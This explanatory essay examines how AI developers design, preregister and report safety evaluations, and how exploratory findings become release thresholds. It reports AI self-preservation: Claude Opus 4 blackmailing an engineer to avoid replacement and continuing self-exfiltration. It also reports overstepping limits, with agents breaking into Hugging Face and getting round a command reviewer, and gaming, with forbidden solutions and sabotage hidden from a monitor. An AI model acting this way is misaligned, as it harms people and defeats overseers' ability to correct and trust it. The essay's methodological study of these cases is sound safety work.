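A strategic researcher could do slightly better by registering the configuration that had worked best on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often so far, but at least 60% of hacks still failed. If the researcher used only one company's models, at least 50% failed, although some of these groups were very small. The protocol also didn't hide real effects. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries to create a true difference, a test on the next model detected it about as often as a repeat test on the same model.

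The tasks concern models as research instruments, so the percentages may not apply to tests of dangerous capabilities. But the method suits a developer, who can refine the tasks, prompts and scoring on the current model, give an outsider a dated copy of the plan, and apply it to the next model before anyone can tune the test to that model. The plan should allow extra elicitation, because a new model may need different prompts to show its full ability.

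### Whether plans go out of date too quickly

The plan for a single experiment doesn't have to last for months, so it can be fixed in advance despite the common objection that models change every few months and a test chosen in spring may be useless by autumn. Thomas and colleagues calculated that a researcher who registered a plan on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of 10.3 days (mean 14.5) for the next qualifying model from the four companies they followed. A researcher interested in only one company's models would wait longer.

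The plan can also describe the model without naming it. Thomas and colleagues recommend listing eligible model families, conditions that anyone can check, such as a minimum benchmark score or a maximum price, and a rule for new model families. A developer can also choose a harder test in advance and state the score on the current test at which it will switch to the harder one.

The objection is stronger for a safety framework, which has to cover several generations of models. A developer can reduce the problem by separating the parts that should last from the parts that will need updating. OpenAI's definition of a High biological capability can apply to many models, while the scores that indicate it may need to change with each new test. A developer still can't plan for everything, and OpenAI decided to revise its framework after the Hugging Face breach. When a plan has to change, the developer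 should publish the old version, the new one and the reason, preferably before running the test. If it changes the plan after seeing the result, its new interpretation of that result is exploratory.

### What STREAM asks a developer to report

A plan helps outsiders only if they can compare it with what happened. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The criteria fall into six groups:

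- **Threat:** what danger the test is relevant to, which scores would rule a capability in or out, and an example question.
- **Construction:** the number and type of questions, and who or what graded the answers.
- **Elicitation:** the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and the methods used to draw out its abilities.
- **Results:** average or maximum scores, the uncertainty around them, and results under other conditions.
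- **Comparison:** how people performed, who they were and how much time they had, or a reason for leaving people out.
- **Interpretation:** what the developer concluded and how the evidence supports it.

Under STREAM, a report gets half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and a full point for also meeting all or most of the rest. The score reflects only how well the developer reports a test, so a poor test can earn full marks if the report lets readers see how poor it is.

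The most demanding criterion, on interpretation, requires the developer to state which results or other evidence could have significantly changed its conclusion. For full credit, the developer must also state whether it registered this beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a developer told British and American government institutes in advance what would raise its model's risk level. The level would rise if at least three of five conditions were met, such as the model beating the average expert on two benchmarks, or novices doing at least 30 percentage points better with its help.

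A developer that can't name any such result wasn't running a decision-triggering test.

The interpretation group also requires the developer to state how long its safety team had to consider the results before release, and to describe any notable disagreements. The developer must predict how much better the model might perform within three to six months as people find better prompts and tools.

### How three published reports compared with the standard

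*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, and were among the most detailed at the time.

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report on at least one test, and eight of these were met fully. No report met any of the other seven, even partly. In particular, none gave example questions, full details of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have changed the conclusion. No single report came close to meeting all 16. For its best-reported test, OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19.

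Omissions can mislead a reader. OpenAI gave o3 an easier, single-answer version of SecureBio's virology test. o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on it, which suggested that o3 was no better. When SecureBio ran its recommended version, which requires the model to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. But the experts took the harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors the model.

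Reed, McCaslin and Righetti all helped write STREAM, so they were assessing the reports against their own standard. Two of them assessed most of the tests separately, and all three settled disagreements together. They then sent the results to the companies for comment. They accept that others could judge the reports differently, and that three reports from one spring can't represent the whole industry or later practice.

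A much broader survey, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), also found large gaps in about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model and measure, the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format or the randomness setting. Some of these details may exist in a paper or system card but not in the databases the survey used.

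### Why strong scores need an explanation

A developer can report its tests in full without showing why they support its conclusion. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) made this criticism of the same generation of models. OpenAI wrote that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which implied that they hadn't yet reached that level. But o3 scored close to the top of one of OpenAI's four biology tests and matched or beat experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain why these scores didn't show a dangerous capability, or what scores would have.

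Stein-Perlman found the same gap at the other companies. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't consistently help with the hardest stages of making a weapon, but published only six multiple-choice results in support. Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 4 to be below its thresholds without making clear which tests the judgement depended on. Anthropic had written about the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 that one set of biology tests was saturated and could no longer rule out a dangerous capability. In the Claude 4 report, it again compared its models with the threshold on that set but didn't mention that it had called the tests saturated.

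The companies may have had good reasons for their conclusions, since high scores on question sets don't prove that a model is dangerous. But once a model scores high on a rule-out test, its developer needs other evidence of safety and has to say what that evidence is.

Stein-Perlman also argued that poor elicitation made the models look weaker than they were. Anthropic measured a score of 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7 on part of a test of AI research skills, while METR had earlier measured 0.51 for the older Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic warned that the two sets of scores weren't directly comparable, but didn't explain the gap. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of this kind rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman chose these examples because they were bad, and acknowledged that too little was public for a systematic analysis.

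Two reports from 2026 answer parts of the criticism. The Astra card shows which scores OpenAI treats as signs of High capability. OpenAI also kept its High safeguards for biology in place, so strong scores no longer conflict with its conclusion, but they raise the question of why the model isn't classified as Critical. Because OpenAI makes a holistic judgement, readers can't tell from those thresholds alone which combination of results would have changed it.

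In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic discounts the model's high scores on short research tasks because none of the 16 employees it surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Sixteen employees are a small panel with a stake in the result, but critics can at least dispute this evidence. The card also lists the tests on which Anthropic thought its own elicitation was weak.

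OpenAI now also documents, for each model, why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. This is close to what STREAM calls for. If OpenAI published those conditions with every model, outsiders could later check whether they had occurred.

### What each kind of evaluation should publish

Readers of an exploratory study mainly need to know how the researchers searched. A single transcript in which a model threatens an engineer is stronger evidence that the behavior is common if the researchers ran the scenario 10 times than if they ran 10,000 variations. Researchers should therefore publish the number of attempts along with the number of successes, and describe the searches that found nothing.

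When Anthropic tried to suppress evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6, it disclosed that it had tried four directions and that only one had a clear effect. If each of four useless directions had a 5% chance of appearing to work, at least one would do so about 19% of the time. Readers who know how many directions were tried can take this into account. Anthropic also used unrelated directions as a control, which provides a further check.

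Transcripts matter because a summary includes only what the researchers noticed. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post complained that Anthropic's report on Claude 4 gave only a few lines to the widely publicized cases in which Claude blackmailed people who planned to replace it. With the full exchanges, outsiders could have judged how far the scenario pushed the model towards blackmail. Anthropic later published a separate study of the behaviour. Researchers may still have to redact private data or dangerous instructions from transcripts.

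For a decision-triggering test, readers mainly need to know the threshold, the reasons for it, when the developer set it and how the result led to the decision. They don't need every question, and publishing the questions could spoil the test for later models and, in biology, help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues ask for one example question, with the sensitive parts removed if necessary. A developer that has to keep other details secret can show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in its report.

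### Access for outside testers

When the questions are secret, the public can't repeat the test, so someone outside the company should. SecureBio ran its virology test on Astra and got a score close to OpenAI's. Such checks are rare. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their survey data. When several organizations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the survey's 5% limit in about half of the cases.

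A tester's access to a model limits how good an outside test can be. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access.

| Level | What testers can do with the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
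| AL2 | Also see some of its internal workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Examine all of its internal activity and train it further | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

More access makes some mistakes less likely. A tester who can only send prompts may be unable to tell whether a model can't answer or won't, but can check if allowed to train the model further or use a version without safety training. Information about the developer's own tests helps outsiders find what the developer missed. With enough time, they can rerun a test that gave a surprising result before reporting it, which reduces both false alarms and missed dangers.

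Evaluators often have little time. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, though some outside assessments last more than 20 working days.

Giving testers access creates risks for the developer. Testers with AL2 access might be able to infer the model's size and design from the probabilities, and a leak from testers with AL3 access could show attackers how to defeat the model's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting testers run deeper analyses through a controlled interface that doesn't give them the weights. They also recommend confidentiality agreements and temporary accounts like those auditors use in other industries. These measures take staff time, and some of the newer technical ones still don't work well at scale.

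The recommendation for AL3 matters more for evaluations that trigger decisions than for exploratory ones. An outside researcher exploring how a model behaves can learn a lot from prompts alone and report the limits of the method. But if the developer will use the test to clear a model for release, limited access makes a reassuring result much harder to trust.

### What the law requires developers to publish

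California requires some of this disclosure under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which the governor signed on September 29, 2025. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI policy, sets out further duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million:

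- They must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards they apply, and how they use outside assessors.
- When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can do this in a system card.
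- They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request.

Developers may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

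SB 53 calls for much less detail than STREAM. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer could apparently comply without publishing an example question, the number of attempts, or the result that would have changed its conclusion. SB 53 is also a weaker form of precommitment than preregistration. A developer must publish a materially changed framework and a justification within 30 days of the change, but that provision doesn't prevent the developer from making the change after seeing the test result.

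In the European Union, regulators receive more than the public does. Developers that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model covered by the code's Safety and Security chapter. They publish summaries of these documents only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive material. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its public summary in Europe and as its published framework in California.

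The Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's powers to request information, demand access to a model or order a recall were due to begin a year later. These powers may allow a European regulator to examine unpublished test details.

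## When exploratory findings are turned into thresholds

When an exploratory study finds a model doing something dangerous, the developer may want to turn the finding into a release test. For example, it might block the release of any new model that blackmails someone in more than 1% of runs of a scenario where an older model often did. Such a rule can mislead even if the study was careful, because the researchers were trying to find the behaviour and didn't need to measure how common it was.

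### A behaviour found by searching is not a rate

Suppose researchers write 500 scenarios that might tempt a model to misbehave, and run each one ten times. Suppose also that the model's true rate of misbehaviour is 2% in every scenario. The chance that it misbehaves at least twice in ten runs of a given scenario is

1 − 0.98^10 − 10 × 0.02 × 0.98^9 ≈ 0.016

About eight of the 500 scenarios will therefore have a measured rate of 20% or more, at least ten times the true rate. There is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will have a measured rate of 30% or more.

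The researchers can catch the mistake by running those eight scenarios again. If they run each one 100 more times, they should expect about two failures per scenario. They have to leave out the original ten runs of each scenario, which they picked because the failure rates were high. Including those ten runs, with their two failures, would raise the estimate for a scenario from 2% to 3.6%.

If the developer skips this step and turns the eight scenarios into a release test with a limit of 10%, the old model has already failed all eight, but a new model with the same 2% rate has about an 88% chance of passing all of them in ten runs each. The developer would conclude that the new model was much safer, and would probably credit the training done in between.

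Luck of this kind can't explain the best-known finding from such a search. In May 2025, Anthropic described a test in which Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and sharing Opus 4's values, and more often when they implied that the replacement's values differed.

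The 84% is high because of the situation that Anthropic chose. Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge, so Anthropic designed the scenario to leave it only blackmail or acceptance. In the same system card, Anthropic called such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models. Both statements can be true, because a model's overall rate depends on how often each situation comes up:

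rate in use = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Here r is the rate of misbehaviour in one kind of situation and w is that situation's share of all use. If one conversation in a million resembles the blackmail scenario, and the model never attempts blackmail otherwise, its overall rate is 0.84 in a million. Running the scenario another thousand times would give a better estimate of r but no information about w. A small w doesn't prove that the model is safe, because in a billion conversations the same model would attempt blackmail about 840 times.

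Anthropic followed the card in June 2025 with a larger study, *Agentic Misalignment*, in which Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers a similar job at a fictional company, with access to its email. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The behaviour therefore wasn't peculiar to Claude, but its rate depended on the details of the scenario. Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs in one version and 96% in another. When the researchers asked Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. The researchers had again deliberately removed the milder options, and they knew of no case in real use.

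These conditions are easy to lose when others repeat the result. The BBC headlined its report on the Opus 4 card *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* (2025). The article explained that the model had only two options and that Anthropic considered such behaviour rare, but someone who read only the headline would think that a threat of removal was enough to cause blackmail.

A developer can still use the scenario as a stress test and require that the model not blackmail anyone even there. Such a test can be useful even if nobody knows how often the scenario would occur, just as carmakers learn from crash tests without knowing how often drivers hit concrete walls. But the developer then needs a reason to believe that a model that behaves well in the extreme case will also behave well in milder and more common ones. That may be a fair assumption if nobody has trained the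 model on the scenario, but it is much less safe once the model must pass the test to be released.

### Training can remove the finding and leave its cause

A developer that needs its model to pass the blackmail test can train it on hundreds of similar stories. The model might learn not to coerce people, or it might learn something much narrower, such as not to mention affairs in emails to engineers, and score just as well.

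In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training older Claude models at Anthropic. When they trained a model directly on cases like those in a test, its score on that test improved but its results on separate audits did not. Training on material much less like the test gave a better result. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training models on documents about Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and on stories of AI systems behaving well, also helped.

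A release rule based only on the test score would have rewarded both kinds of training. The separate audits revealed the difference because they tested for similar faults in other settings. The experiments used older models, and newer ones may generalize differently from the same training. A developer can still make the same comparison on any model if some tests are withheld from the people who train it.

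The Opus 4 card describes two problems whose causes Anthropic could trace. Some early versions of the model took on the persona of a deceptive AI, probably because their training data included published transcripts from an earlier Anthropic experiment on deception. Early versions were also far too willing to follow harmful system prompts, and would plan terrorist attacks when told to. Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out a relevant dataset. Restoring it was one of several changes that largely solved the problem. If Anthropic had only trained the model to refuse the particular attacks in the tests, the dataset would still have been missing.

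#### What Astra's zero can show

OpenAI's agents were running the hacking exercises in ExploitGym when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. In response, OpenAI built the version with a forbidden second target. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach such targets in 56% of tests and that Astra never did. OpenAI ran the models in a simulation of the benchmark, instructed them to develop exploits, and left out the safeguards it uses in its products. Astra solved some of the exercises legitimately, so it did not score zero by refusing to work.

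OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the number of runs. Even a small number would show that the two models differ, since a model that misbehaves 56% of the time has only about a 0.03% chance of ten clean runs in a row. The number matters more for estimating how low Astra's rate is. By the 3/n rule, 30 clean runs would put an upper limit of about 10% on that rate, and 300 would lower the limit to 1%.

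The choice of test also favors the newer model. OpenAI wrote it because earlier agents had failed in this way, just as the imaginary researchers kept the eight scenarios in which the old model had done worst. A later model with different weaknesses would look better on the test than it really was. OpenAI had also focused on training Astra to respect security restrictions and stay within its authorized scope, but didn't say in the announcement whether this training included exercises like the ones in the test. If it did, the zero may partly reflect the kind of narrow learning that Kutasov and colleagues found, which would make it weaker evidence that Astra had learned to respect boundaries in general.

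Results from other tests are mixed. In one, an automatic reviewer rejects an agent's command, and the agent fails if it retries a similar command or exploits a weak configuration to get around the reviewer. OpenAI reports that Astra never tried to circumvent the reviewer. But in simulated office work, Astra looked for a way around barriers in 19% of runs. That is a large improvement on Sol and suggests that the change extends beyond hacking exercises, but the zero in the reviewer test doesn't measure how often Astra crosses boundaries in other settings.

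Tests derived from incidents can also lead to real improvements. In its work on long-running agents, OpenAI turned failures it had observed into adversarial evaluations. It found that models that improved on them also behaved more safely once deployed, which the evaluation scores alone couldn't have shown. The models may have improved partly because OpenAI looked for a cause. They were getting worse at remembering instructions as a task went on, so it trained them to remember, and the resulting model stayed within its instructions for longer.

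### A measure of progress can make a poor limit

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers pace their work partly by perplexity, a measure that researchers had long used to follow training. During pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. Researchers then test it on N tokens of text that it hasn't seen:

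log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower score is better. A model that scores 0.9 is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.5 equally likely tokens, because e^0.9 is about 2.5. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that progress on this kind of prediction underlies most other advances in AI. He published OpenAI's scores so that developers could begin to agree on a shared measure. The scores cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and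 by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Perplexity has advantages for tracking progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that it has remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It also requires no elicitation in the usual sense, because testers read the probabilities directly and don't have to find the prompt that produces a model's best performance.

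Perplexity may also be a better basis for a limit than the amount of computation used in training, which California uses in SB 53. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed training most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, with less than the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. Better methods had let Anthropic get more from each operation. A developer that made only such models could stay under California's threshold with some of the strongest systems in the world, but their perplexity would reflect at least some of the improvement.

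#### The limit OpenAI proposed

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of Pachocki's proposal. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them. He also expects models to get better at recognizing tests. He therefore wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a definite milestone. One such milestone might be a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

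On November 30, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary also headed *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if OpenAI and its competitors settle the details. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news analysis, points out that the proposal leaves open both the first cutoff and the evidence needed to pass it. No score can trigger a decision until both are specified.

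A precise limit would also need precise measurement. The window Pachocki describes is only 0.02 wide. OpenAI would have taken about eleven months to cross it at its 2022 to 2025 pace, but would take about seven weeks at its 2026 pace. Small differences in how a developer measures its score could determine whether it has to stop now or can finish another model first.

#### Kaplan's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

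Loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for solving problems, writing code and behaving well. To show how much this leaves out, Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Faisal gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
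|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have had to stop GPT-4.5 but could have released o3, which was more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, also showed little difference in loss. For much of that time, anyone who followed only the loss of OpenAI's models would have missed most of the company's progress.

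Kaplan also objects that a developer could game the limit. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a report from the technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng, summarizes his argument that a developer could, with almost no effort, adjust its training so that the loss looked worse without making the model weaker. Developers usually have an incentive to raise their scores on capability benchmarks, but this limit would give them an incentive to make their models look less capable.

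Even an honest developer can change its model's loss per token by dividing text into tokens differently. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 180. The loss per token is 1.2 if the developer divides the passage into 150 tokens, and 0.9 if it divides it into 200. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit. Measuring loss per character would solve this problem, but the companies would still have to agree on the same test text. Each now uses its own data, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of the two curves.

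The remaining objection is that a limit meant to make AI safer could push developers towards a riskier method. If it applied only to pretraining, they could build smaller pretrained models and rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unwanted behaviour. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Goodhart's law applies here too, because the damage would come from how developers adapt to the limit as well as from errors in the measure.

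Kaplan would instead combine a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also have outside auditors work inside the companies to check the numbers. These measures also have problems. A capability score depends on how well testers elicit the model's abilities, and a test of evading monitors works only if the model tries to evade them. Kaplan also has an interest in the outcome, because a limit on loss per token could stop Anthropic before it stopped OpenAI. But his main evidence comes from OpenAI's published losses, and the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is hard to dismiss.

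The two positions overlap. Pachocki asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan thinks companies should keep sharing their models' losses. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls perplexity a natural metric to track and create limits around in many possible schemes. Kaplan also writes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper bound, which suggests using it more modestly, as a trigger for further testing. A rule could require developers to run fuller tests when a model's loss is low, because the model is probably at least as capable as older models with a higher loss. The rule shouldn't exempt models with a high loss from testing, because reinforcement learning may have made them far more capable than their loss suggests.

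### Whether people look less when findings can block a release

If any worrying result can stop a release, a company can reduce delays by testing for fewer kinds of misbehaviour, which gives a manager who wants to release on schedule a reason to prefer a less thorough team. Suppose a team investigates several unrelated kinds of misbehaviour, and each investigation has a 5% chance of finding something that blocks the release. A team that investigates ten kinds has about a 40% chance of delaying the release, and a team that investigates 50 has about a 92% chance of delaying the same model.

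This is an argument from incentives, and nobody appears to have documented an AI developer cutting back its exploratory testing for this reason. Such cases would be hard to document, because test scenarios that nobody wrote leave no record. A company could also do less exploratory testing without anyone deciding to. It might start an investigation a week later, or assign the two researchers best at finding problems to other work.

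The first broad alignment assessment in an Anthropic system card, the one for Claude Opus 4, is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it. The release process Anthropic described in the card centered on dangerous capabilities, and the company presented the alignment assessment as a pilot. Anthropic then published a lot of unflattering material. Besides the blackmail, it reported that when a user seemed to be doing something seriously wrong and the system prompt encouraged initiative, Opus 4 sometimes locked the user out of computer systems or emailed journalists and the police. Anthropic might have published just as much if each finding could have stopped the release, but its researchers would have had to defend every scenario to colleagues waiting to launch.

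Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic presumably didn't welcome the publicity about the blackmail result, but it published a larger study of the same behaviour a month later and kept investigating alignment in later system cards. But bad publicity harms a developer less than cancelling a model, so this doesn't settle what would happen under a stricter rule. Outsiders could get better evidence if developers published how many scenarios they tried and how many hours they spent on each model. If those numbers fell sharply after a release was blocked, outsiders would have reason to ask why.

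A rule can also lead developers to do more exploratory evaluation. If a developer must complete an open-ended investigation before each release, as the EU's code requires of its signatories, it can't release sooner by skipping the work. It could still do the investigation badly, but it would have to take responsibility for the result.

### The cost of waiting for a formal test

A developer that ignored every exploratory finding until it had a validated test would avoid most of these mistakes, but it would also release models with known faults. Anthropic had no threshold for how readily Opus 4 should help plan a terrorist attack when a system prompt told it to. It saw early versions do so and changed the training several times before release, because the behaviour was clearly unacceptable whatever its exact rate.

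Other findings are harder to judge. If the context indicated that Opus 4 had already begun to copy itself out of Anthropic's servers, or was making money on its own after escaping, it would generally continue. Anthropic found that its ordinary training barely discouraged this and added specific training only very late, so the behaviour was still largely present in the released model. The company did not regard it as an immediate threat because it believed that its security could stop a model of Opus 4's ability, and because in its other tests the model generally avoided starting such attempts. Those were reasonable grounds for a decision in May 2025, but the first depends on the model's ability, so Anthropic would need a new argument for a stronger model that behaved the same way.

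OpenAI also acted without waiting for a formal test after the Hugging Face incident. It paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and tightened the isolation and monitoring of its systems. It held back certain larger training runs for longer, and restarted the main one on August 28. A single incident couldn't give a useful estimate of how often agents would break into other companies' systems, but it showed that they could and sometimes would. A two-week pause did much less harm than another break-in would have.

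The response can therefore be proportionate to the evidence. If eight scenarios out of 500 look alarming, a developer can spend an afternoon rerunning them before considering a bigger step. If the behaviour persists, the developer might add monitoring or restrict what the model can access while researchers look for the cause. Cancelling the release usually requires stronger evidence, unless the behaviour is so dangerous that even a small chance of it is unacceptable.

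In May 2025, Anthropic presented its first broad alignment assessment as a pilot. By September 2026, alignment tests could keep a finished model from the public. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. Jain's explanation implies that OpenAI had standards, but it doesn't show how exact they were or whether the company set them before seeing the results.

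## When threshold tests are expected to explain a model

Developers can also make the reverse mistake and treat a pass or fail on a threshold test as a description of the model. Such a test shows only whether the model scored above or below a chosen level. Choosing safeguards or predicting what the next model will do usually requires knowing why the model got that score, whether it would do as well in other settings, and how far it is from the ability that matters.

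Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 left all of this open. The company's policy then had a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model reached if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works remotely. A lower threshold concerned software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic reports these results, among others, in the model's system card:

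| Test | Level to reach | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software problems (lower threshold) | More than half of 45 problems | 21.24 problems on average |
| Speeding up low-level machine-learning code | 100 times faster | 190 times faster, or 427 with an experimental scaffold |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times faster |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language | 90% of test cases | 98.2% of basic cases, 65.83% of complex ones |
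| A suite of small research projects | 0.6 | 0.6124 |

### What a pass or fail leaves out

Opus 4.6 fell just short on the software test for the lower threshold but passed most of the research tests for the higher one. It seems unlikely that the model was better at research than at fixing software. Part of the explanation is probably how Anthropic scored the tests, since it averaged the software score over ten attempts but reported the best of 30 on many of the research tasks. On one forecasting task, the model reached the required level in a single attempt.

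The passes also differ in margin. Opus 4.6 beat the required speed for training a language model more than eightfold, but scored only 0.0124 above the threshold on the small research projects, where its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had already scored 0.604.

Even a large margin is hard to interpret. On the task of speeding up low-level code, Anthropic estimates that a 4-fold speedup takes a human expert about one hour, a 200-fold speedup about eight hours, and a 300-fold speedup about 40. With the standard scaffold, Opus 4.6's best result was therefore worth a little less than one working day. With the experimental scaffold it was worth more than a working week. (The card's summary compares the 427-fold result with the 300-fold mark, but the test's own threshold was 100-fold, which the model passed with either scaffold.)

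A pass doesn't show how the model achieved it, either. When Anthropic had Claude compare results across the research tests, it found that Opus 4.6 had consistently used forbidden solutions in two parts of a code-speedup test. Anthropic doesn't think such problems changed the overall picture, but the score alone couldn't have revealed them.

A test result under one set of conditions doesn't establish what will happen under another. In a test of sabotage, Opus 4.6 had to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. It succeeded in 16% of attempts with its extended reasoning switched off, and in 46% when it could plan in a scratchpad that the monitor couldn't read. If a developer had set a limit of 30%, the model would have been under it in the first version of the test and over it in the second.

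### What remains after a model passes a rule-out test

Once a model passes a rule-out test, the developer can no longer use that test to clear it. How much the pass should raise suspicion depends on how many harmless models would also pass:

odds of danger after a pass = odds before × P(pass if dangerous) / P(pass if harmless)

If every dangerous model passes a test but only 5% of harmless ones do, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by 20. If 90% of harmless models also pass, it multiplies those odds by only 1.1. A failure would still be very informative, but capable models no longer fail. The test therefore barely changes the developer's opinion, and the developer has to look for other evidence.

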